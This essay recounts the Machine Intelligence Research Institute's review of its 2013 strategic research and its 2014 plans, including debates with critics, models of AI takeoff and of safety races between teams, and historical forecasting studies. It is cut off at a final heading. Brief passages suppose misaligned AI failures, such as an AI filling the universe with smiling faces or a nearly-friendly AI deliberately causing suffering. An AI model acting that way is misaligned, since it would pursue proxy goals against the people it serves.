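# MIRI's Review of Its 2013 Strategic Research and Its Plans for 2014

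## MIRI's turn to mathematical research in early 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. On 8 February 2014 it published *2013 in Review: Strategic and Expository Research*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Muehlhauser went through what MIRI had written in 2013 about how advanced AI might arrive and what people could do about it beforehand, judged how useful that writing had been, and set out what MIRI would do differently in 2014.

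The post is the third of six parts that Muehlhauser planned for MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The parts were to cover operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research (MIRI's name for its technical work), fundraising, and a strategic plan for mid-2014. He began the series about eight months after MIRI had made its technical work the priority. In the first part, he warned that the review would be mostly qualitative, because MIRI had found no numbers that tracked what it cared about, and personal, because the staff did not all see things the same way. The February post is therefore one executive's assessment of work that MIRI had recently decided to give a minority of its research budget.

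MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. For its first four years it consisted only of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did early research on how to make a powerful AI safe. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, and according to the fourth part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, this continued until the turn to mathematical research in 2013. MIRI did this outreach mainly through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason well.

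### Three kinds of research

Muehlhauser sorted MIRI's research into expository, strategic and Friendly AI research.

Expository research explains existing work that nobody has yet set out clearly or briefly enough. Muehlhauser counted it as research because finding the right sources and organizing the ideas often takes a lot of research. One example is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", in which he and Anna Salamon laid out the case that AI might come to far exceed human intelligence.

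Strategic research is the study of how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to push it towards good outcomes. It needs more new thought and modelling than exposition does. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is strategic research on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which opened a series of posts on strategy, lists other strategic questions, such as how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how hard it is to build a safe AI. One item on his list, which came from a workshop in 2011, was the value of strategy compared with direct technical work, a question MIRI had to settle for itself in 2013.

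Friendly AI research is about the technical problems in designing an AI that can improve itself stably and has humane values. One of Muehlhauser's examples, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", covers how a program that rewrites its own code could be confident that the new version will keep the properties its designers wanted.

The categories overlap. Yudkowsky had labelled his paper on takeoff an open problem in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser classed it as strategy. Most of the 2013 writings on strategy were also partly expository, so Muehlhauser did not try to separate strategy from exposition in most of his review.

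### The April 2013 strategy

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) explained its change of strategy in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. It had previously worked on research, rationality training and the Summit, and would now do only research. The rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Singularity University, a Californian teaching organisation, had acquired the Summit, and MIRI kept only a small role in producing it. MIRI had also decided to put less effort into public outreach and to move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, after dozens of hours of planning between January and March and advice from more than twenty outsiders.

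MIRI had provisionally decided to pull back from outreach before that planning, in mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the Summit, according to the second part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The sale closed in December 2012. If it had fallen through, MIRI would have kept running the conference. The April strategy gave two reasons for keeping to the decision. It was unclear that more outreach would achieve much. Also, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were now speaking to the public about AI risk with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

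MIRI's expository papers had been very useful, more because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month than because of journal publication. But a good stock of such papers already existed. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were about to publish a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, and Bostrom was writing a scholarly book on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. MIRI doubted that more exposition would add much to these and chose not to spend heavily on it in 2013, though Muehlhauser revised this judgement within a year.

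MIRI viewed strategic research more favorably. It considered further strategic work highly valuable, provided the quality was high, and continued doing it. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on it. Strategic research would still take only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons.

First, good strategic research was hard to buy. Very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. A critic soon noticed the tension between this last point and MIRI's doubts about exposition.

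MIRI also believed it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side, and MIRI had become a hub for the subject by hosting workshops. The claim is plausible, but it depended heavily on Yudkowsky, who was also one of the few people able to do the strategic work.

Finally, mathematical research attracted academic attention more easily than strategic research. Strategic work on AI risk is interdisciplinary and speculative, and it depends on assumptions that other academics may not share, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting these assumptions or caring whether the problem matters to society. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result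 within hours of its appearing on the blog. This is a single case, and attracting a comment is much less than getting outside mathematicians to work on the problems.

Within Friendly AI research itself, MIRI prioritized mathematics over philosophy for similar reasons. The philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confused to state precisely. Good work on them was hard to buy and was less well received in universities. MIRI hoped to turn them into mathematical problems in time, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information.

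MIRI planned to hold small workshops at about $5,000 each, describe open problems for outside mathematicians and host visiting fellows. It might not hire anyone, since workshops were a cheaper way to learn how to produce such research. By the end of the year it had held five workshops, attended by 35 different researchers. The fourth part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* records that it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Shulman, whom the April strategy had counted on for strategic research, was not among the five.

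### Muehlhauser's own reasons

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had reached the same decision through different reasoning. On 27 October 2013 they explained that reasoning to three sceptical acquaintances from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. The three were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript the following January.

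Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should gather people who could work through the theory and start, because civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect it to. Muehlhauser agreed that somebody had to begin, but most of his reasons concerned strategy. He expected to learn some important facts about strategy only by trying to build safe systems, such as how close a slightly flawed Friendly AI is to something worse than an AI that is merely indifferent to people. He also thought that technical problems attracted abler people than strategic ones did, and that some of those people would then turn to strategy. He was already starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book and bringing in workshop participants. On LessWrong, a discussion site that MIRI ran, he gave Paul Christiano as an example. Christiano came to the field through a puzzle about cryptographic boxes for AI,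 spent more than 200 hours talking with Shulman, and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the field's most useful strategists. Finally, other organisations, including FHI and CFAR, had taken up strategy, community-building and rationality training, which had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

On this account, MIRI turned to mathematics partly to advance its strategic research indirectly, which would work only if mathematicians came and some of them then moved to strategy. Steinhardt doubted the case for recruiting mathematicians because he was not sure they had the best skills for the problem. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreement, Karnofsky thought many of the hardest problems, if they proved relevant at all, would be easier to solve later with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that development might move too fast to leave time for that.

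They also disagreed about what it would take to interest academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve half or four-fifths of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else. If he was right, getting the academic attention that made mathematics attractive would take a great deal of his own time, which was MIRI's scarcest resource.

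### The charge of neglecting strategy

The sharpest criticism of the new priorities came from Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor who had attended MIRI's 2010 workshop on decision theory. It appeared in the comments on Dai's older post, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). Dai could not understand why MIRI was making a big push to popularise Friendly AI work but "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy. Few talented people worked on strategy, and Dai saw no harm in attracting more. Dai suggested that MIRI could write about strategic problems on LessWrong or hold workshops on them, as it did for mathematics.

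Muehlhauser replied on 2 September 2013 that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He said he had begun a series on strategy, published analyses and interviewed experts, and that MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years and most of its publications were about strategy. He pointed to the reasons in the April document. Dai had seen an earlier version of it during the planning. Muehlhauser added that even if Friendly AI was extremely hard, an AI with 120 points of safety effort was surely better than one with 40.

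Dai, who had followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog, conceded the first point and asked why Muehlhauser did not post the analyses in both places. One analysis that Muehlhauser had cross-posted drew eleven comments on LessWrong and none on MIRI's blog. The arithmetic about safety points did not persuade Dai at all. He argued that an AI with almost the right values might be worse than an indifferent one, because a small error in the design of an AI that cares about people could lead it to cause suffering deliberately. Muehlhauser replied that evening that an earlier discussion had persuaded him of this, and that the question deserved more analysis than anyone had published.

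Dai also suspected that popularising Friendly AI problems did net harm, since people who came for the safety questions might drift into making AI more capable. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later changed its mind. Muehlhauser deferred that question to an in-person meeting with Yudkowsky a few days later. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, was a bad one even given what people knew then, partly because a small team could never have been confident of finding every hidden problem. Steven Byrnes replied, partly as devil's advocate, that listing a plan's faults doesn't settle much without a better plan to compare it with. Another commenter, who had been in close contact with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, doubted that building such an AI had been the main plan at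 all. Muehlhauser, at least, had told Dai in 2013 that he thought a nonprofit had little chance of building Friendly AI first, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere.

The argument in the original thread narrowed to the analysis that nobody had written down. Muehlhauser held that new strategic insights had become very hard to find, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy ones over fifteen years. Participants in MIRI's strategy meetings kept arriving at arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and never published. Dai thought this was crazy. He quoted the April strategy to Muehlhauser and asked how MIRI could complain that outsiders couldn't catch up for lack of clear writing, yet doubt the value of more exposition in the same document.

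Muehlhauser admitted that the wording was at fault and added the phrase "of the kind we can easily purchase" to qualify the doubt about exposition. The phrase was not there in April. He had meant introductory material, which twenty or more people could write, some of them cheaply. But paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not have made them write up their unpublished analysis faster. Muehlhauser had tried paying other people to interview them and write up the notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, and he was also running the organisation.

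This removes the contradiction, since MIRI could doubt the worth of another introduction and still want the unpublished analysis. But it does not answer Dai's practical suggestion that, if the insiders were not going to write, outsiders needed only to catch up with what was already public. Dai argued that MIRI was wrongly discouraging outsiders by telling them they had to know more. Muehlhauser said he did not want to discourage anyone, and agreed that people could contribute without rediscovering everything the insiders knew. He did not rebut Dai's objection to the argument from academic attention, which was that the greater ease of spreading mathematics is no reason to prefer it unless spreading it does comparable good. He left that, too, for the coming meeting.

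Muehlhauser did try one remedy, which was to post rough thoughts instead of a polished, fully referenced analysis and see whether they started a useful debate. On 27 September 2013 he posted "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI" on LessWrong, about whether making people more intelligent would improve the odds of a safe AI. He later reported in the thread that the experiment seemed to have failed, though one reader told him that the post had been useful.

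## The strategic research of 2013 and how MIRI judged it

Muehlhauser counted four papers that MIRI published itself in 2013, four papers aimed at journals, four book chapters, nine in-depth analyses and fourteen short ones on blogs, and sixteen interviews with experts. The count somewhat overstates the year's new work, because the chapters were written in 2011 and 2012, and one was a shortened version of an older paper by Yudkowsky. Journals were still considering two of the four papers aimed at them.

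But the count leaves out work that outsiders could not see. MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book, and more than 15 on a book by the economist Robin Hanson about whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a scanned human brain as software.

### How fast an AI could improve itself

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a smarter machine, which could build a smarter one still, in what he called an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how strong this feedback would be. The key quantity, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, is how much more mental work an AI can do after using its work to get better algorithms or more and faster computers. The size of that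 gain determines whether the process dies out or keeps growing.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's output depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough to control by hand, only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released at once had reached 1.0006 by themselves, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could tell the safe case from the deadly one because he understood the atoms, and nobody understands the design of minds that well. Yudkowsky was not arguing that minds behave like uranium.

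He then described three positions on what k might be for an AI:

- **Below 1.** Most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gains only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring 6.908 units. Adding these to the original investment raises the return to just 6.915, and after that it barely moves.
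- **Slightly above 1.** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it grows exponentially without exploding. A single AI would be small beside it, so AI would speed up growth gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double in between a month and a year.
- **Far above 1.** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the step before, so better brains were not getting exponentially harder to make. People have also never been able to spend the gains from their discoveries on redesigning their own brains, as an AI could.

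Yudkowsky held the third view with some confidence, though he admitted that this version of the evolutionary argument was badly oversimplified. He proposed that each side write its position as explicit growth curves and say which curves the historical record rules out. Researchers could then put the positions into one common model and, ideally, assign probabilities across it. He expected at best a handful of yes-or-no answers, and thought the whole project would take at least a PhD thesis. He did not expect it to predict when AI would arrive. His median estimate was 45 years earlier than Shulman's, and neither of them could see how to get strong evidence about the timing.

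MIRI commissioned Katja Grace, a visiting fellow, to collect some of the history that such a model would need. For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), she gathered competition results, rating lists, published benchmarks and comments from specialists. Where she could, she separated gains due to better software from gains due to faster hardware.

| Area | Improvement | Part played by hardware |
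|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Performance up 5–15% a year in competitions | Small, since the machines changed little |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | About half |
| Physics simulations | Large gains, in examples picked to show progress | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record up 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
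| Operations research (such as production planning) | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None, since testers ran old and new versions on the same machines |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

In the areas where Grace could compare software with hardware, software had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year overall but very uneven on individual problems. Grace followed 189 satisfiability problems that organisers had used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. After two years, the best programs needed 35% less time on average to solve them. The programs improved by 24% a year on the hardest problems and by only 9% on the easiest.

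Grace called the report a collection of first glances and warned that many of its figures were probably too high, because people keep records where progress is fast and some of her sources had chosen examples to show large speedups. The finding on machine learning was also soon out of date, as AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had noted by 2017.

Grace's data have a bigger gap when applied to Yudkowsky's question. A return is output divided by input, and she could measure little except output. Chess programs may have improved steadily because work on them was equally productive each year, or because more people worked on them each year. These explanations imply different values of k, and her data are not enough to determine which is correct.

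The report was relevant to one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought that a single AI would probably pull ahead of all the others, but had become less sure, partly because open-source chess programs had "undeniably" sped up progress by letting programmers share ideas. Grace looked for this effect in the ratings. She found decades of steady progress, a large jump in 2008 and almost nothing afterwards, so there was no recent burst for open source to explain. The top program's developer credited open-source code for much of its strength. Still, Grace's data weakened a claim that Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading researcher, had taken as obvious.

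### Competition between AI projects

How carefully a team builds an AI may depend on who else is trying to build one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

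A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher maximum capability µ makes skill matter more compared with reducing safety, because a team gains little by giving up some safety when capabilities are widely spread.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

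Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

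If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team and the level of enmity e. The leader sets its safety level s to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is just low enough that undercutting isn't worthwhile for the second team. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster.

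Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can also raise the risk, and that teams are safest when they know nothing. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Making all capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only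 its own when both µ and enmity are low.

The paper contains no data, so its results depend on its assumptions. For example, the zeros in the table assume that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to give up enough speed. Whether this is possible was a large part of what MIRI was trying to find out through its technical research. The more robust advice is probably to reduce enmity, by building trust or merging projects. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make that trust harder to build, even though their result on information might seem to favour secrecy.

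### Whether anyone can plan decades ahead

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked how anyone could act on the risk from AI given how little people knew about it. When Muehlhauser questioned him, it turned out that Aaronson's doubt depended on his belief that AI was centuries away. Muehlhauser wanted to test a stronger objection, that even if AI might arrive later this century, nobody can know so far in advance what would help. In June 2013 he asked Jonah Sinick to look for historical evidence, and Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) published their emails as *Can we know what to do about AI?*

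The answer mattered for MIRI's new priorities. If narrowly targeted actions rarely do any good decades later, that is a reason to favour broad measures, such as improving how institutions make decisions, over doing mathematics for a future AI.

Muehlhauser began with three apparent successes, taken from a paragraph that he and Salamon had cut from an earlier paper because they had no time to check it. None of them turned out to be good evidence. The physicist Leo Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis, but Sinick thought the danger was obvious and near. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of reactor safety made many small predictions in a specialised field, so it was weak evidence about the few large judgements that planning for AI requires.

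Svante Arrhenius, who worked out in the 1890s how carbon dioxide warms the planet, was the most interesting of the three. His equation has lasted, but he badly misjudged how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. Anyone who acted on his forecast would have burned more fuel and done harm.

Sinick changed his mind completely about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources. Before reading it, he noted that its four authors were all about 31 or younger, concluded that they had overlooked that scarce resources could be replaced with others, and was ready to stop investigating. Muehlhauser pressed him to find out what the book actually argued. Two weeks later, Sinick had read most of it and reported that it discussed substitution at length, qualified its claims carefully, made few strong predictions, and had been misrepresented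 by both critics and admirers.

Sinick's judgments of the other cases also call for caution, because he made most of them after only a brief look. He thought that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had been naive to fear that automation would soon cause mass unemployment and had relied too much on one big idea. When a reader challenged part of this in the LessWrong comments on *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, Sinick conceded that one of his criticisms came mainly from a general belief about how people behave rather than from anything he knew about Wiener. The reader objected that the project was supposed to gather evidence, so Sinick should not draw conclusions from his prior beliefs alone.

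Two cases looked promising but needed many more hours of research. One was China's one-child policy. The other was India's recovery from its 1991 economic crisis, where Sinick could find no way to check a claim that a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation had helped. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) presented its findings as initial and drew no confident conclusions. This caution was right, because a few hand-picked successes and failures can't show how often long-range planning works.

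Muehlhauser returned to the question years later at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. This time he looked for systematic studies, but they did not help much either. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, old forecasts are often too vague to score, forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with.

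### Five goals and no measures

Muehlhauser wrote that the year's work had "largely accomplished" its goals, but his comments on the five individual goals are more modest.

**Testing MIRI's assumptions and understanding people who might disagree.** He found that cheap, strong tests were hard to find. The interviews had weakly confirmed some assumptions. Greg Morrisett, an expert on secure software, agreed with a MIRI post arguing that mathematical proofs make a system safer without guaranteeing its safety. The historical studies were only small steps towards a test. In the second, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six ways in which a past event could resemble the arrival of human-level AI, such as unpredictable timing and the need for difficult global coordination. They found the financial crisis of 2008 similar enough to give "some small reason"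 for concern, because regulators and bankers had ignored unlikely disasters and nobody had clear responsibility for preventing them. They thought climate change resembled AI less, partly because policy-makers had less to fear from it personally.

As for learning new things that could guide strategy, Muehlhauser reported only small changes of mind. One interview taught him something about how long computer chips would keep improving, and another taught him something about the state of automated mathematical reasoning.

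He had no good sense of how well the research had made it easier for other researchers to contribute, and said that such effects usually take years. He was optimistic because research in other fields tends to lead to more research. His one example was that Yudkowsky's paper had made Grace's possible, but he admitted in a footnote that MIRI still had to commission hers. When Yudkowsky announced his paper on LessWrong, he had hoped that economists would take up its open problems. Outside researchers did later make some use of the work. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) cited Grace among the earlier attempts to measure progress in algorithms, though its subject was computing in general, not superintelligence.

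He gave a clear yes only to the question of whether the work had built relationships with researchers who might one day help. Each interview took only a few hours of staff time, and many had put MIRI in touch with useful experts. It was still unknown whether those experts would contribute anything.

**Explaining parts of MIRI's argument.** He again lacked good measures of success, but readers often told him that a post had clarified something. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had both linked to his post on combining models when explaining their own methods.

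These verdicts are Muehlhauser's impressions, based on his own reasoning and a few conversations with people who already followed MIRI's research closely and so were likely to think well of it. The only numbers he offered were page views, which don't measure whether readers learned anything. "When Will AI Be Created?" had the most, about 15,500, and the page for Yudkowsky's paper on takeoff had about 3,500. The figures favour older pages and leave out PDF downloads, so they especially undercount readers of the formal papers.

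Muehlhauser had explained the lack of better measures in the review's operations section, and took much of the blame. MIRI's goals were hard to measure, and its executives had spent so much time in 2013 improving the office, payroll, donor records and similar things that they made little progress on measurement until late in the year. He had also set no deadlines for working out how to measure its goals, partly because the task felt too abstract to schedule and partly because MIRI's main work usually felt more urgent. He called these poor reasons. By the end of the year MIRI had begun trying a system of targets and performance indicators that Intel and Google used.

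### What ten theses would buy

Muehlhauser had told Dai that the easy insights about superintelligence were mostly found already. On the second goal, he said that these insights did not make it clear how to get a good outcome, so researchers should accept that it "might take 10 PhD theses worth of work" to get one 2:1 Bayesian update on something that mattered for strategy.

A Bayesian update multiplies the odds on a claim by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a strategist starts at even odds, or 50%, that takeoff will last less than a year. A 2:1 update in favour, which takes ten theses, raises the odds to 2:1, or 67%. Five such updates, which require fifty theses, multiply the odds by 32 if they are independent, raising them to 32:1, or 97%. A strategist who started at 10% would be at 78% after the same five updates.

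The calculation assumes that all five results point the same way, which nobody can count on. If a study gives the right answer two times in three, whether the claim is true or false, each result shifts the odds by a factor of two in one direction or the other. Even if the claim is true, the chance that five such studies all support it is only 13%. If three support it and two go against it, the odds end at 2:1, which ten theses might have achieved instead of fifty.

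The updates must also be independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, the result of one study would not help us predict the result of another. That seems unlikely for the field as it was in 2013. Grace had been Yudkowsky's research assistant on his paper before she wrote her own, and both thanked Muehlhauser, Shulman, Christiano and Sotala for their help. Both papers also drew on some of the same history, such as the record of computer chess. Students advised by this small group would probably share its assumptions and mistakes. If the first update is 2:1 and each of the next four is only 1.2:1 because of the overlap, fifty theses would raise the probability from 50% to about 81%. Theses from different disciplines, using different data and supervised by people who doubted MIRI's views, would bring it closer to the full 97%.

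The figure of ten theses was a guess, and Muehlhauser used it to argue for bringing in more researchers, given how much was at stake. In his paper on takeoff, Yudkowsky held such work to a stricter standard, under which information has value only if it might change what someone does. He was already so confident of an intelligence explosion that a formal model supporting his view would not have changed his plans. By that standard, moving from 50% to 67% is worth ten theses only if a strategist would make some decision differently at 67%.

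## The plans of February and June 2014 and what MIRI did that year

Muehlhauser could not measure what the 2013 research had achieved, but he knew roughly how many hours it had taken, and this shaped his plans for 2014. In February he drew lessons about interviews, exposition, critics and Bostrom's book, and promised short descriptions of research projects for students. In June he published a plan for the whole organisation that included less strategic research.

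### Interviews

According to MIRI's February post, a short analysis typically took 5 to 25 hours of staff time, an in-depth one 10 to 60, and an interview only a few hours. At those rates, the year's 14 short posts took 70 to 350 hours and the 9 long ones 90 to 540. The total is 160 to 890 hours, or about 4 to 22 working weeks for one person. If "a few hours" means four, the 16 interviews took about 64 hours in all.

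Interviews also attracted readers. The ones with Aaronson and with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, who studies computer chips, each had about 13,500 page views, more than any of the year's other strategic or expository writing except "When Will AI Be Created?". But the comparison of hours makes interviews look more efficient than they were, because it leaves out the expert's own time and because an interview mostly brings out what the expert already thinks. An interview could not have replaced Grace's data on algorithms, for example. Muehlhauser claimed only that interviews were efficient for some of his goals.

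Muehlhauser had published the 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, or 2.66 a month, and he aimed for at least four a month in 2014. The total for 2014 was 54, or 4.5 a month, according to MIRI's review of that year. But nearly all of them had begun in 2013 or early 2014, so many were probably under way when he set the target. Around the middle of the year MIRI gave interviews a lower priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing, though Muehlhauser did not explain how he judged this. MIRI published only two in 2015, according to its *2015 in review* (2016).

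### Writing up what MIRI already knew

Muehlhauser now thought that an hour spent on exposition was usually worth more than an hour spent on new strategic research. MIRI and FHI had an unusually large stock of strategic analysis that they had finished but never clearly explained. Suppose a question takes 100 hours to think through and 40 to write up. If the thinking is already done, the public can have the result after 40 more hours of work, while a new question of equal value would take 140. The difference would be even larger if one useful update took ten PhD theses, as he guessed it might.

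This is compatible with MIRI's April 2013 doubts about exposition, which Muehlhauser had since limited to introductory material. The February post makes a good case for clearing the backlog, but it doesn't explain who would do it or offer a new way to get the insiders' analysis written up, which was the problem Muehlhauser had described to Dai.

It is hard to tell whether MIRI shifted towards exposition in 2014, because Muehlhauser merged the two categories in his next review and called everything strategic research.

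### Talking to critics

Muehlhauser wanted to decide what to write by talking with intelligent critics who resembled the people MIRI hoped to influence, such as AI researchers and very rich philanthropists. MIRI would then write whatever was most relevant to their objections and talk to them again. If they still objected, MIRI would find out why, and might discover a flaw in its own thinking.

MIRI had already tried the first step in October 2013, at a meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky opened by admitting that the three of them often told each other how bad MIRI's strategy was, even though he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

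The conversation produced a list of specific disagreements. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that optimises for the number of smiling faces instead of for human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found such a failure implausible. They also thought that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, was a fairly realistic prospect and that people could inspect its internal state without too much difficulty. Yudkowsky thought an oracle would be very hard to build, and that programs often start out opaque and become only partly transparent later. When Steinhardt drafted a summary, Yudkowsky felt it expressed his views poorly, so MIRI's published version sets Steinhardt's wording beside Yudkowsky's own.

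A second conversation with Karnofsky, on 16 January 2014, is a better example of the method's value. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary by Karnofsky. Much of the first nine pages of the transcript concerns a misunderstanding about the term "existential risk". Karnofsky took it to mean events that would wipe out humanity more or less at once, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential, including never settling space.

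Another apparent disagreement was about "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's essay on how much value humanity loses if it never colonises the stars. Karnofsky kept meeting people who concluded from it that reducing existential risk was the most important cause, without asking whether others were neglecting that work. Yudkowsky agreed with this objection and suggested a joint statement. Karnofsky did think existential risk was probably neglected. When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on such risks, Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures, a foundation that worked with GiveWell, already had.

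The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much anyone can know about the distant future. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," Karnofsky said, whereas people who simply did good had a strong record. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed about the record but worried that faster economic growth might do harm in the long run. Growth could speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research, because safety research is harder to divide among many researchers and funders working in parallel. They were much less sure of this than of an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky thought the whole dispute might stem from different views of how AI would develop.

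MIRI kept talking to both men. It met Steinhardt again on 21 January to discuss topics including how to communicate research, and published the transcript three days after the February post (MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser (2014) then published an email exchange, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about future-oriented philanthropy*. But the review of 2014 gives no example of MIRI hearing an objection, writing about it and returning to the same critic. At least four of that year's fifteen analyses answered critics who had argued in public, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, but MIRI did not report going back to ask whether the replies had changed anyone's mind.

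The choice of critics also limited what MIRI could learn, because Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei all belonged to the effective altruism movement and were willing to spend hours on the subject, unlike most AI researchers and philanthropists.

### The survey of MIRI's influence

The February post suggested, as a first way to measure impact, asking some of the people MIRI hoped to influence how its research had affected them. There is no sign that MIRI did this, and its review of 2014 contains no results from such a survey. In *Assessing our past and potential impact* (August 2015), MIRI advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait for the wider academic community to respond. MIRI was still looking into ways to ask independent researchers for public feedback. A year later an external review was under way, but it covered MIRI's research programme, which by then was almost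 entirely technical, so it would not have shown whether the interviews and essays of 2013 had influenced anyone.

In the discussion of an outside proposal, *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, one commenter argued that people should first agree on which results would count for or against MIRI, because otherwise supporters and sceptics would both read the answers as confirming what they already believed.

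### Bostrom's book and the reading guide

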